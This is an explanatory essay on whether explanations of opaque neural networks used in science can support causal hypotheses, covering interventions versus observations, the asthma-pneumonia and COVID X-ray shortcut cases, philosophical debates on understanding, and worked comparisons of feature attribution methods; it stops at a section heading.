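# Can black-box neural networks in science yield testable causal hypotheses?

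## Prediction, explanation and cause

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, or parameters, which a computer tunes on examples until the function's outputs match known answers. Scientists use neural networks to predict how proteins behave, which genes a cell switches on, who will develop a disease and how a brain responds to a picture. Many of these predictions are very accurate, but they come without the reasons that scientists often want. Someone who can predict which patients will get worse, for example, would usually also like to know what to change to prevent it. Researchers have built many methods for explaining what a trained network does, and some scientists now treat the explanations as clues to how nature works. How far anyone can trust those clues depends on a few distinctions, mostly from statistics.

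In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026) give the example of a network that predicts whether patients in critical care will die. The data for each patient include features, such as age and existing conditions, and a recorded outcome. Training compares the network's output with that outcome and repeatedly adjusts the parameters to reduce the error. Because learning is only this adjustment, the network can use any regularity in the data that reduces the error, whether it comes from human physiology, the habits of one hospital or the way a clerk filled in a form.

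Anyone who has the file for a trained neural network can read every parameter and redo every multiplication. People still call the network opaque, or a black box, because reading the parameters doesn't help them understand it. Each parameter contributes to a huge number of predictions, and none has a label. Mengaldo (2024), in *Explain the Black Box for the Sake of Science*, considers it impractical for now to explain fully how a network uses its data. Mengaldo instead asks what data the network relied on and leaves it to scientists to work out why.

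### Observing and intervening

A network trained on observational data estimates P(Y | X), the probability of an outcome Y among cases where X has a given value. A scientist looking for a cause wants P(Y | do(X)), the probability of Y if X were set to that value for everyone. Pearl, Glymour and Jewell (2016), in *The Effects of Interventions*, use ice cream to show the difference. Ice cream sales and violent crime both rise in hot weather, so sales predict crime fairly well, but closing every ice cream shop would not change the crime rate. In a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, do(X) deletes every arrow that points into X, because X no longer responds to its usual causes. Once the arrow from temperature to sales is deleted, nothing connects sales to crime.

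The two quantities can even point in opposite directions. In another of their examples, 700 patients choose whether to take a drug. Of those who take it 78% recover, against 83% of those who don't, so the drug looks harmful. But it helps men (93% recover with it, 87% without) and it helps women (73% against 69%). The overall figures mislead because women recover less often in general and make up most of the drug takers. To find out what would happen if everyone took the drug, one computes the recovery rate separately for each sex Z, then averages using the mix of men and women in the whole population:

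$$P(Y \mid do(X=x)) = \sum_z P(Y \mid X=x, Z=z)\,P(Z=z)$$

With 357 men and 343 women, this gives recovery rates of 83.2% with the drug and 78.2% without it, a gain of five points, whereas the raw comparison showed a loss of five. A network trained only on drug use and recovery would reproduce the loss, which would be correct as a prediction about the next patient who chooses the drug.

The formula works here only because someone knew that sex influences who takes the drug, and not the other way round, which can't be learned from the table of results. Pearl (2009), in *Causal inference in statistics*, makes the general point that we can't learn from the joint distribution of symptoms and diseases whether curing the symptoms would cure the disease, even with data on the entire population. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) cites a proof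 by Bareinboim and colleagues that for almost all causal models, observational data don't determine the effects of interventions. So a larger observational dataset or a more accurate network doesn't solve the problem, but an experiment can. A network trained on randomized experiments does estimate P(Y | do(X)), at least for the variables that the experimenters set.

### Asthma and pneumonia

In the mid-1990s a large project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit the high-risk patients and treat the others at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes the project and reanalyzes one of its datasets, which has 14,199 patients, 46 features for each, and a death rate of 10.86%. Neural networks were the most accurate models in the original project. On another of its datasets, a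 network reached an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a standard statistical method. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random patient who died as riskier than a random patient who survived, so guessing would score 0.5. On the dataset of 14,199 patients, the network's lead over logistic regression was only about 0.02.

The project also tried a less accurate method that produces readable rules. One rule was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma are less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. Doctors consider asthma a serious danger in pneumonia, but the pattern in the data was real. Hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that fewer of them died.

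Nobody found the asthma rule inside the neural network itself. The team reasoned that if the rule learner had picked it up, the network surely had too, and might contain similar patterns that no one would notice until patients came to harm. They therefore did not use the network on patients. Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues fitted a model that adds up one visible curve per feature, plus a few terms for pairs of features. It did slightly better than logistic regression (0.857 against 0.843), and the asthma pattern was visible in it. The model also showed two patterns that the original project had missed, in which chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain appeared to lower the risk. The team again suspected that these patients received earlier and more aggressive care. That explanation is a hypothesis even for asthma. Caruana (2017) recalls in *Intelligible Machine Learning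 for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* that the doctors thought about the rule and said that these patients "probably" went straight to hospital or intensive care.

Suppose a doctor concludes from this pattern that asthma protects people from dying of pneumonia, and sends a patient with asthma home. The low predicted risk came from patients who received the hospital's usual care, which this patient will no longer get. Lasko, Strobl and Stead argue in *Why Do Probabilistic Clinical Models Fail To Transport Between Sites?* (2023) that the model correctly estimated a patient's chance of surviving with usual inpatient care, but its users wanted to know the chance of surviving at home. The original researchers had stated their assumption that the two would be similar for low-risk patients. The assumption fails for patients with asthma, and later retellings mostly omit it.

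Under the hospitals' existing practice, asthma may really have lowered a patient's chance of dying because of the care it triggered. But the doctor's decision changes that care, so the relevant quantity is P(death | asthma, do(send home)), and the records of admitted patients contain very little information about it. Schulam and Saria (2017), in *Reliable Decision Support using Counterfactual Models*, argue more generally that when people's actions shape the training data, the relationships a model learns depend on the policy behind those actions and fail once the policy changes. They therefore think Caruana and colleagues' remedy, editing the asthma term by hand, doesn't address the deeper problem.

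The critics disagree about which intervention the model should assume. Lasko and colleagues want it to predict the risk if the patient goes home. *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare* (2023) argues that the proper target is the risk if all patients received the same quality of care, which could rank patients differently. Caruana notes that an insurer would want neither, because its costs depend on what happens under current practice, which is what the original model predicts.

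### Confounders, mediators, colliders and suppressors

In this example, care lies on the causal path from asthma to survival. Other variables may relate to a supposed cause and its effect differently, and the correct way to handle a variable depends on that relationship.

- A confounder is a common cause of two variables: ice cream sales ← temperature → crime.
- A mediator lies on the path from a cause to its effect: drug → blood pressure → recovery.
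- A collider is a common effect of two variables: asthma → hospital admission ← severe pneumonia.
- A suppressor is unrelated to the outcome but improves the prediction by removing noise from another feature: age → blood pressure ← disease.

The suppressor is the least familiar of these. In the example from Haufe and colleagues, age has no bearing on who has the disease. Blood pressure differs between sick and healthy people, but it also changes with age, so a good model uses age to subtract that change.

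Statisticians "adjust" for a variable by comparing only cases that share its value, as with men and women in the drug example. Adjusting for a confounder removes a false association. Adjusting for a mediator hides a true effect. If the drug works by lowering blood pressure, comparing patients with equal blood pressure at the end of the study makes it look ineffective. Adjusting for a collider creates a false association. If doctors admit people with asthma even when their pneumonia is mild, then asthma goes with mild pneumonia among admitted patients, and asthma will seem protective whether or not these patients get better care. The pneumonia model's data came from hospitalized patients, so this could also account for part of the asthma pattern.

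No statistical test sorts variables into these positions. Pearl points out that the common definition of a confounder, anything correlated with both the treatment and the outcome, fits a mediator equally well. The direction of the arrows has to come from an experiment or prior knowledge.

### Three questions about a feature

People who ask which features "matter" may be asking which features change the model's output, which ones vary with the outcome in the data, or which ones cause the outcome. The answers come apart easily:

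| Feature | Does editing this input alone change the model's output? | Does it vary with the outcome? | Would changing it in the world change the outcome? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age, when it only shifts blood pressure | Yes | No | No |
| A symptom, in a model that predicts the disease | Yes | Yes | No |
| A drug that works only through blood pressure, in a model that also has blood pressure as an input | Not necessarily | Yes | Yes |

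In the last row, the drug is a real cause, but a model can predict just as well without using it because blood pressure already contains all the predictive information the drug would add.

Most of the popular explanation methods explain a model's output. Feature attribution, the most common kind, gives each input a score for its contribution to a prediction. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026) gives an example using SHAP, a widely used attribution method. The average patient's risk is 10% and one patient's is 15%, and SHAP divides the 5-point difference into +2 for age, +4 for blood pressure and −1 for current medications. The −1 describes only how the model arrived at 15%, and does not mean that the medications benefit the patient. An input may also score highly because it stands in for an unmeasured cause, as ice cream sales would for temperature in a crime model without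 temperature data.

Scientists do make this mistake. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) collects statements from published applied papers, including the claim that one feature is more important than another "for the underlying phenomenon", and finds that no standard attribution method supports them without strong extra assumptions. Haufe and colleagues report that many popular methods give substantial scores to suppressors, so we can't even conclude from a high score that the feature varies with the outcome.

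### From a model to an experiment

Using a neural network to reach a finding about causes takes four steps: fitting the network to data, explaining the network, stating a hypothesis about the world, and testing it with an experiment.

A model can fit its data using a pattern that exists only in that dataset. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, deliberately produced this error. They took 4,800 pictures each of cats and dogs, stamped a faint watermark on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, and trained networks to tell the animals apart. The networks reached an AUC of 0.92 on new pictures stamped in the same proportions, but only 0.79 when the watermark was equally common on cats and dogs. A test on held-out pictures from the original source would not have revealed this drop.

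An explanation can misdescribe the model. Clark and colleagues ran five attribution methods on these networks and on others trained with an uninformative watermark or none. If attributions reflect what a network has learned, the watermark should have scored much higher in the networks that relied on it, but it scored high in all of them whenever it was visible in the test picture. Its visibility explained more than 45% of the variation in the scores, while whether it had been informative in training explained at most 3%. A simple edge detector, which doesn't use the networks at all, produced similar maps. These were image classifiers, where a watermark is visually striking, and the result may not hold for a table of clinical measurements.

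Oh and Jin (2026) argue in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* that the hypothesis can be wrong even when the model and the explanation are both flawless. Researchers judge a model's reliability by comparing its predictions with outcomes, and an explanation's faithfulness by comparing it with the model. Neither comparison involves the mechanism that produced the outcomes, so improving reliability or faithfulness cannot show that the model works the way nature does. A perfect explanation of a perfect pneumonia model would still report that asthma lowers the predicted risk. Oh and Jin accept that explanations can supply candidate hypotheses if these are supported by prior theory, evidence from better-understood systems or the prospect of a test. Mengaldo is more hopeful and wants scientists to look for discoveries wherever a network's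 use of the data departs from accepted knowledge. But that proposal assumes the model is causal, and Mengaldo warns that spurious correlations could mislead scientists.

Finally, an experiment can change more than the experimenter intended. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) describe a case from zebra finches in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*. Abruptly silencing one brain region also disrupts circuits downstream, and the birds stop singing at once. When researchers destroy the region permanently, the birds recover their song after a while, so the immediate loss of song doesn't show that the region produces it. Pearl, Glymour and Jewell point out more ordinary versions of the problem in drug trials, where participants drop out, skip their pills or misreport what they took. In the notation, do(X) means setting X without intervening on anything else, which a real experiment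 only approximates.

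## Why accurate but opaque models are hard to use in science

An accurate model may have learned a pattern produced by the data collection method, and it may fail on cases unlike its training data. Even where its predictions are correct, it may not give scientists a mechanism to build on.

### The COVID-19 X-ray audit

Computer scientists call the first of these problems shortcut learning. A shortcut is a cue that correlates with the outcome but is irrelevant to the phenomenon, like the watermark on the dog pictures. In 2020 several research groups reported networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays very accurately. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2021) examined what such networks had learned. Research groups tend to publish instructions for building a model rather than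 the trained model, so DeGrave's team built a representative network and varied it. The team audited hundreds of models, according to Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*.

Many of the published models were trained on data in which all the COVID-19 X-rays came from one source and all the others from another. This is a flaw because any systematic difference between the two sources, such as the typeface of a label, then separates positives from negatives perfectly. The team copied this design in their first dataset, which combined a collection of 408 positive X-rays taken from websites and figures in scientific papers with 112,120 negative X-rays from a single American hospital. The second dataset was meant to be cleaner, with all 1,596 positive and 96,270 negative X-rays coming from the Valencia region of Spain.

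Networks trained on the first dataset did very well on new pictures from the same sources, but lost half their predictive performance on the Valencia pictures. The team measured performance by AUC. Halving the AUC itself would leave the networks no better than guessing, so "half" presumably refers to the margin over guessing. Networks trained on the Valencia pictures also did well on pictures from Valencia and badly on pictures from elsewhere. This surprised the team, who had expected data from one region to contain fewer shortcuts.

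The team tested two less worrying explanations for this drop, and neither seemed to account for it. One was that the networks were too complex, but a much simpler network and a logistic regression showed the same gap. The other was that the task had changed, since X-rays published in scientific papers probably show clearer signs of disease than those of everyone with a positive lab test. The gap remained when the team relabeled the Valencia X-rays, counting one as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19.

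To find the cues, DeGrave and colleagues first made saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that contribute most to a prediction. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted arrows, the corners of the picture, the diaphragm, and the small letters that mark the patient's left or right side. Next, the team trained a second kind of network to make negative X-rays look positive and positive X-rays look negative. The altered pictures reliably fooled the original classifiers. The network changed the cloudiness of the lungs, which is a real sign of the disease, but it often changed the side markers and the picture's borders as well.

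Finally, the team edited X-rays by hand. In one pair, swapping the side markers of a positive and a negative X-ray raised the network's log odds of COVID-19 for the negative one by 13.85, which multiplies the odds by about a million. Only four of 1,000 random patches of the same size had a larger effect. Moving the shoulders in a negative X-ray to the top corners, where they tended to appear in positive ones, also raised the odds sharply.

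These edits are experiments on the network, and they are much better evidence about it than the maps alone. Nobody would conclude from them that side markers cause COVID-19, but if the marker were a gene, the same result could easily be misread as evidence that the gene causes the disease.

Testing at another hospital doesn't catch every shortcut either. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks can detect a patient's sex, and the direction the X-ray was taken from, even at new hospitals. If either is correlated with COVID-19 at both hospitals, a network can use it and still pass the test at the second one. They concluded that only a minority of their models' performance came from real signs of the disease. The harm was probably limited, since DeGrave told the university's Allen School (2021) that clinical use of these models was "rare or nonexistent".

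The problem is older than COVID-19. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018) describes a network trained on chest X-rays from two hospital systems. It reached an AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two systems and 0.815 on X-rays from a third. Ranking patients only by their hospital system's average pneumonia rate scored 0.861 on the two-system test. A network could therefore achieve most of that test performance by recognizing the hospital system, a shortcut made possible by combining training data from two systems with different pneumonia rates.

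Newer networks still perform worse on data from outside the collection they were trained on. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found consistent drops across many network designs and four large collections. AUC fell less than AUPRC, which drops when many of a model's positive predictions are wrong. AUPRC also drops when a disease is rarer in the new data, so some of the loss may not come from shortcuts.

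*A Generalizable Artificial Intelligence Model for COVID-19 Classification Task* (2022) reports steady performance, with AUCs between 0.79 and 0.82 at the original hospital system and in three outside collections, but at its fixed threshold the model missed about half of the COVID-19 cases in every dataset. Steady performance could also reflect a shortcut that works in all of them. However, *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* used networks that were each built to react to one kind of shortcut, and found no sharpness or contrast shortcuts in data from the same three outside sources. It did find both in COVIDx, a popular public dataset.

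### Outside the training conditions

Even without misleading labels, a network can fail when conditions change. Buijsman and Durán (2024), in *Epistemic implications of machine learning models in science*, discuss a network that replaced a slow part of a climate model. It was trained on the inputs and outputs of a physical simulation and reproduced them accurately, but it could not handle sea-surface warming of more than 4 degrees, which took temperatures above those in its training data. This matters because climate models are used largely to describe conditions that nobody has recorded yet. The philosopher Suzanne Kawamleh, whose analysis they report, argues that the network failed because it doesn't represent convection, the physical process that relates the variables. Equations for convection constrain the predictions even where there are no data.

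AlphaFold 2, which predicts a protein's shape from its sequence, has been far more successful. One reason, according to a paper that Buijsman and Durán quote, is that the library of known shapes for single protein domains is essentially complete, so new cases rarely fall outside it. Even so, AlphaFold 2 predicts the fold of a single hemoglobin chain, although in nature that fold would never exist without heme, the iron-containing molecule the chain holds. The network had learned the results of folding without the physics that produces them. Its successor, AlphaFold 3, has narrowed this gap by predicting how proteins fit together with small molecules. But a biologist who wants to know how a chain folds, step by step, still needs more than the final shape.

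King (2026) writes in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* that people usually give a predictive model its problem, variables and measure of success. The model doesn't necessarily form explanatory hypotheses or design an experiment to decide between them.

### Is opacity the real obstacle?

Sullivan (2022), in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, disputes the view, held by many philosophers, that opacity is to blame for all these difficulties. Her main example is a model that anyone can follow. The economist Thomas Schelling placed two kinds of coins on a checkerboard to represent people of two races. If fewer than 30% of a coin's neighbors were of its own kind, he moved it to the nearest free square. The board ends up segregated, even though the rule requires only 30% of a coin's neighbors to be of its own kind.

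For years the model showed only how segregation could arise, because nobody had evidence that such preferences drive where people move. Sullivan calls this lack of evidence link uncertainty. Researchers later found some limited evidence that they do, and the model then helped to explain actual segregation, although nothing in it had changed. It also doesn't matter whether the model is implemented with coins or computer code, since the result is the same. Sullivan thinks the same goes for neural networks such as Deep Patient, which predicts diseases including schizophrenia and severe diabetes from medical records. On this view, understanding is limited by the lack of evidence connecting what the model picks up to what causes the disease.

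The comparison is imperfect, though, because Schelling's rule showed researchers what to look for, so they could ask people about their neighbors, while Deep Patient's parameters don't suggest any such study. In later work, Sullivan locates the problem in the high-level features a model relies on rather than in its inner details, which seems to concede that someone has to find out what those features are. Zednik and Boelsen (2020), in *The Exploratory Role of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, therefore count link uncertainty as a kind of opacity, though they admit that this is mostly a matter of terminology. Jensen (2026), in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, treats machine-learning models as phenomenological models, which describe a regularity without its mechanism, whereas Sullivan compared them with toy models like Schelling's.

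The philosopher Florian Boge distinguishes not knowing how a network works from not knowing what it has learned. The X-ray team never worked out how the layers of their networks turned pixels into a diagnosis, but they found that the networks had learned to use side markers, and that was enough to reject the networks. So Sullivan seems right that scientists can do without the details of the computation. But the team needed explanation methods to discover which link was broken, and a scientist with no idea what a network has learned can't collect evidence for the link.

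### Predicting without understanding

Beisbart (2025), in *Digging deeper with deep learning*, sets a stricter test, asking whether a forecaster who relies on a network's correct prediction of a thunderstorm understands why the storm occurs. Drawing on several theories of understanding, Beisbart holds that the forecaster needs an explanation, which is an argument that uses something like a law or a cause to conclude that the storm occurs and contains nothing irrelevant. The explanation must be correct, at least in its main respects. The forecaster must also accept it, have good reason to accept it, and be able to reason with it, for instance about what would have happened if the air had been drier.

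Neural networks can forecast the weather well without helping scientists understand it. One group used almost no meteorology to build an ensemble of 32 networks whose forecasts were only slightly worse than those of a leading physical model, and later networks have outperformed such models. Beisbart argues that even if one of these networks contains an explanation of a storm, scientists typically don't know whether it does, so they can't accept the explanation, justify it or reason with it. The argument covers only ordinary networks, not those designed for the specific problem or specially trained to be explainable. Beisbart also allows that scientists could learn about the weather by studying a network as part of a longer investigation.

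In neuroscience, an older method of reading arm movements from brain activity adds up the preferred directions of many neurons, each weighted by how strongly it fires. This method is easy to understand but inaccurate, and the newer neural networks that outperform it are much harder to follow. The philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta concludes that neuroscientists must trade understanding for accuracy, and that writing out a network's equations wouldn't make it easier to understand because there would be too many terms.

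Crook and Kästner, in *Don't Fear the Bogeyman*, reply that Chirimuuta confuses how easy a model is to understand with how much it can teach people about the brain. They accept the trade-off for individual models. But neuroscientists want to understand the brain, and they can combine what they learn from a complicated network with results from other methods. Crook and Kästner hold that someone understands a phenomenon to the extent that they can predict it roughly without exact calculation, answer a wide range of questions about it, and control it or at least describe how to.

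This argument answers the claim that a trade-off is unavoidable. It doesn't show that anyone gains understanding from a given network, because it assumes that people can interpret the network, even if that takes a lot of work. Control also requires knowledge of what interventions do, which a model fitted to observational recordings can't supply by itself.

### Solutions that no physicist understands

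Some physicists worry that interpreting AI's answers will stop being feasible. In *AI's black box problem*, Malone (2026) asks what happens if AI produces answers that people can't or don't understand. Mario Krenn, who researches AI for physics at the University of Tübingen, expects computers to find such solutions in physics, probably in the near future. He calls this the "dystopia of future science" and considers it unacceptable, because the goal of physics is to understand everything from first principles. His remarks appear in an excerpt from Grace Huckins's book *The Prediction Revolution*, which Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026) summarizes. Krenn still thinks tools, perhaps AI tools, could break the solutions into pieces that people can manage.

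Been Kim, a researcher at Google DeepMind, wants to teach people some of what neural networks have learned. Kim borrows the idea of a "zone of proximal development" from education research, meaning the range of things a learner can do with help but not yet alone. In one study, chess grandmasters learned concepts from AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess-playing system, by solving puzzles with no verbal explanation. They got better at the puzzles, and their comments suggested they had grasped some of the ideas behind the system's moves, but it is hard to judge how complete their understanding was.

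So people can learn some machine-learned concepts, at least if they are already among the best in the world at the task. Newsroom America also reports the magazine's doubts about applying the method to science, which has no obvious equivalent of chess puzzles and where researchers have to explain their methods to colleagues. Chess also differs from science in that its rules are fully known, and a grandmaster can try out one of AlphaZero's concepts in the next game. A doctor who learned a concept from the X-ray networks in the same way might learn to notice side markers instead of signs of disease.

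### Ideas that others can check

In *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, Duede (2022) argues that philosophers worry about opacity because they overlook how scientists often use networks. Philosophers of science have long separated the context of discovery, where people come up with ideas, from the context of justification, where they give reasons to believe them. Opacity is a serious problem when a network's output is itself the finding, as with a diagnosis or a predicted protein structure, because nobody can examine the reasons behind it. It does little harm if scientists only take an idea from the output and justify that idea by other means.

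Duede's first example comes from the mathematics of knots. Mathematicians describe a knot by its invariants, quantities that stay the same however the knot is bent. Some are geometric, while others, including a number called the signature, are algebraic. Researchers who suspected a connection between the two kinds trained a network to predict the signature from the geometric invariants. It was right about 78% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. This gave them reason to think the two kinds were connected, but didn't show how.

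They then measured how sensitive the network's error was to each input. It was most sensitive to three quantities: the longitudinal translation λ and the real and imaginary parts of the meridional translation μ. The mathematicians used these to define a new quantity, the natural slope Re(λ/μ), and conjectured how it relates to the signature. Their first conjecture had counterexamples, but they proved a corrected version. The proof doesn't rely on the network, so it would be valid even if the network had been wrong about every knot.

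In Duede's account, a network's accuracy is reason enough to pursue an idea. Knots are a favorable case for this view because the researchers computed their data from mathematical definitions, which left out misleading cues like the hospitals and side markers in the X-ray data, and because a proof can confirm the result. But the X-ray networks were also very accurate on held-out images, and anyone who had used them as a guide to the disease would have wasted a lot of time.

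Zednik and Boelsen defend a similar role for explanation methods in empirical science. One method looks for a small change to the input that would change the output. Applied to a bank's credit model, it tells applicants what would improve their score, because the model makes the decision. Applied to a medical model, it only suggests what might happen. In their hypothetical example, Deep Patient predicts a lower risk of diabetes if a patient loses weight and has no sleep apnea, so researchers run experiments to see whether excess weight matters mainly in people with sleep apnea. Zednik and Boelsen accept that causal conclusions drawn from a model are insecure and recommend them as starting points. This caution is necessary because the same method would suggest giving patients asthma if it were applied to the pneumonia model.

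If Duede is right, interpretability matters most for choosing and shaping hypotheses and much less for justifying them. The knot researchers had nothing to prove until they knew which inputs mattered. If the method had picked the wrong three inputs, they would have lost some time but would not have ended up with a false theorem. In a laboratory, each test may take months and a network can suggest thousands of candidates, so a poor choice wastes much more time.

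The division of labor also works only if the test is independent of whatever caused the network's error. Duede requires scientists to justify a hypothesis by different means from those that produced it, and more data of the same kind may not meet that requirement. For example, someone who guessed from the X-ray networks that people with COVID-19 have higher shoulders could check this on thousands of new X-rays from the same two sources and wrongly find it confirmed.

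## Feature attribution: how the scores are computed and checked

The sensitivity measure that the knot researchers used to pick three inputs is a simple form of feature attribution. Researchers have proposed dozens of formulas for scoring features. Four common ones, the gradient, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and Shapley values, can give different scores for the same prediction because they measure different things.

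A function with two inputs is enough to show most of the differences:

$$f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 + 2x_1x_2$$

Suppose a model uses this function to predict how much a patient will improve, where x₁ is the dose of a drug and x₂ is the dose of a booster. At (1, 1) the prediction is 3. For the drug alone it is 1, and for the booster alone it is 0, because x₂ appears only in a product with x₁. Such a product is an interaction, and attribution methods have to divide its contribution between the two features.

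### The gradient

The gradient score, which people also call saliency, is the rate at which the output changes when one feature changes slightly and the others stay fixed:

$$A_i = \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}$$

In the example, the derivative for x₁ is 1 + 2x₂ and the derivative for x₂ is 2x₁. At (1, 1) these are 3 and 2. Raising the drug dose from 1 to 1.01 would raise the prediction by 0.03, and the same change in the booster would raise it by 0.02. The scores add up to 5 although the prediction is 3, because a gradient doesn't divide the output among the inputs.

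A gradient can miss a feature that the prediction depends on. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a tiny network whose output rises from 0 to 1 as its only input, x, goes from 0 to 1, and stays at 1 after that. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so x gets a score of zero, even though the output would be 0 if x were 0. A gene could likewise get a score of zero if its activity were above the level where the prediction stops rising.

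### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues' solution was to collect gradients over the whole range instead of at one point. The user first chooses a baseline x′, an input that stands for the absence of the features, such as a black picture. The method then follows the straight line from the baseline to the actual input, averages each feature's gradient along the way, and multiplies this average by how far the feature has moved:

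$$IG_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

The line from the baseline (0, 0) to (1, 1) consists of the points (α, α), where α runs from 0 to 1. The gradient for x₁ at each point is 1 + 2α, which averages 2. The gradient for x₂ is 2α, which averages 1. The scores are therefore (2, 1), which add up to 3.

The scores always add up to f(x) − f(x′), the difference between the output for the input and the output for the baseline. This property is called completeness. In practice, a computer replaces the integral with a sum over points on the line, and Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the total within 5% of that difference. They advise users to check the total and add points if it is off.

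### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. To score features, one starts from the baseline, switches the features to their actual values one at a time, and records how much the output changes at each switch. A feature's Shapley value is the average change in output when it is switched, taken over all possible orders.

The example has only two orders. If x₁ goes first, the output rises from 0 to 1, and then x₂ raises it from 1 to 3, so x₁ gets 1 and x₂ gets 2. If x₂ goes first, the output stays at 0, and then x₁ raises it to 3, so x₂ gets 0 and x₁ gets 3. The averages are 2 for x₁ and 1 for x₂, the same as with integrated gradients.

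Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced SHAP, the common implementation. Let F be the set of all features, S a subset without feature i, and v(S) the output when only the features in S have their actual values. Then

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. The number of subsets doubles with each added feature, so software normally estimates the sum from a sample. Many subsets also correspond to inputs nobody has seen, such as a record with an adult's age and a newborn's weight. Sundararajan and colleagues suspected that a network's behavior on such inputs could distort the scores.

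Integrated gradients and Shapley values don't always agree. In another example from Sundararajan and colleagues, the output is the smaller of two features, x₁ and x₂, with an input of (1, 3) and a baseline of (0, 0). Integrated gradients give x₁ the whole score of 1, because it is the smaller feature all along the straight line from the baseline to the input. Shapley values give each feature one half, because the output stays at 0 until both features have changed from their baseline values to their actual ones. Sundararajan and colleagues, who invented integrated gradients, admit that preferring either answer seems somewhat subjective.

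| Method | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 3 | 2 | How fast the output changes when this feature moves slightly from its present value |
| Integrated gradients | 2 | 1 | This feature's share of the rise from 0 to 3 when both features increase together |
| Shapley values | 2 | 1 | The average change from switching this feature on, over both orders |

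Without the drug, the prediction would fall by 3, not by the drug's score of 2, because the booster does nothing alone. The function 2x₁ + x₂, which has no interaction, would also get the scores (2, 1) from both integrated gradients and Shapley values. Someone who saw only these scores might conclude that the booster raises the model's prediction on its own. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't address interactions between features.

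### DeepLIFT

DeepLIFT also compares an input with a baseline, called a reference, but doesn't need gradients at many points. It runs the network on both and measures how much each internal unit's value changes. For each unit, it divides the change in output by the change in input, then multiplies these ratios backward through the network to get a score for every feature. As with integrated gradients, the scores add up to f(x) − f(x′).

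The disadvantage is that the scores can depend on how the network is wired. Sundararajan and colleagues describe two networks that give the same output for every possible input. They use ReLU units, which pass on positive numbers and turn negative ones into zero:

$$\text{ReLU}\big(\text{ReLU}(x_1) - 1 - \text{ReLU}(x_2)\big) \quad\text{and}\quad \text{ReLU}\big(\text{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) - \text{ReLU}(x_2)\big)$$

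At (3, 1), both networks output 1. With (0, 0) as the reference, the procedure above gives (1.5, −0.5) for the left network and (2, −1) for the right one, while integrated gradients give (1.5, −0.5) for both. DeepLIFT likewise has no single answer for the drug and booster example, because the formula alone doesn't determine how a network would compute it. Lundberg and Lee showed that DeepLIFT approximates SHAP when the reference is the average input, assuming that the features are independent and the network is linear.

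### Choosing a baseline

Apart from the gradient, all these methods explain a difference from some baseline, and changing the baseline can reverse the ranking. If the baseline in the example is a patient who already takes the drug, (1, 0), instead of one who takes nothing, the output rises from 1 to 3. Only the booster differs between the two patients, so the booster scores 2 and the drug scores 0. With the baseline (0, 1), the drug would score 3 and the booster 0. All of these scores are correct, but for different comparisons.

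*Local Additive Feature Attribution* lists the usual baselines: all zeros, the average input, examples from the training data, and references suited to the type of data, such as a blurred picture. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that gives an output near zero and contains no signal. The second condition is necessary because someone could alter a picture imperceptibly so that the network's output for "elephant" is zero. If that picture were the baseline, the attribution scores would partly reflect the alteration.

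A black picture meets both conditions for many image networks, but the factor (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) is then zero for any pixel that is already black, so that pixel gets no score even if the network relies on it. This would matter on an X-ray, where air looks dark.

SHAP usually replaces a single baseline with an average over many cases, so it needs a rule for filling in a missing feature. Suppose x₂ is always an exact copy of x₁, both average 0, and a model's output is x₁. For a case where both are 1, one option is to fill in x₁ with values from other cases, regardless of x₂. Then x₂ gets a score of 0, which is correct in that the model never uses it. The other option is to fill in x₁ with values that are plausible given x₂. Knowing x₂ then reveals x₁, so each feature gets a score of one half. The two options are guaranteed to agree only when the features are independent, and measurements from one cell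 or one patient rarely are. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP by the second option, but several of their methods for estimating it assume independence, which amounts to using the first.

Lundberg and Lee also proved that Shapley values are the only additive scores with three properties, including that the scores add up to the output and that a feature's score never falls when a model changes so that the feature contributes more. The theorem applies only after someone has decided what a missing feature means, and integrated gradients have their own uniqueness theorem based on different requirements. It therefore doesn't show that SHAP is the correct method, though people sometimes read it that way. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* concludes that every attribution method relies on assumptions. It cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks by Krishna and colleagues, in which the median rank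 correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones.

### A test with planted variants

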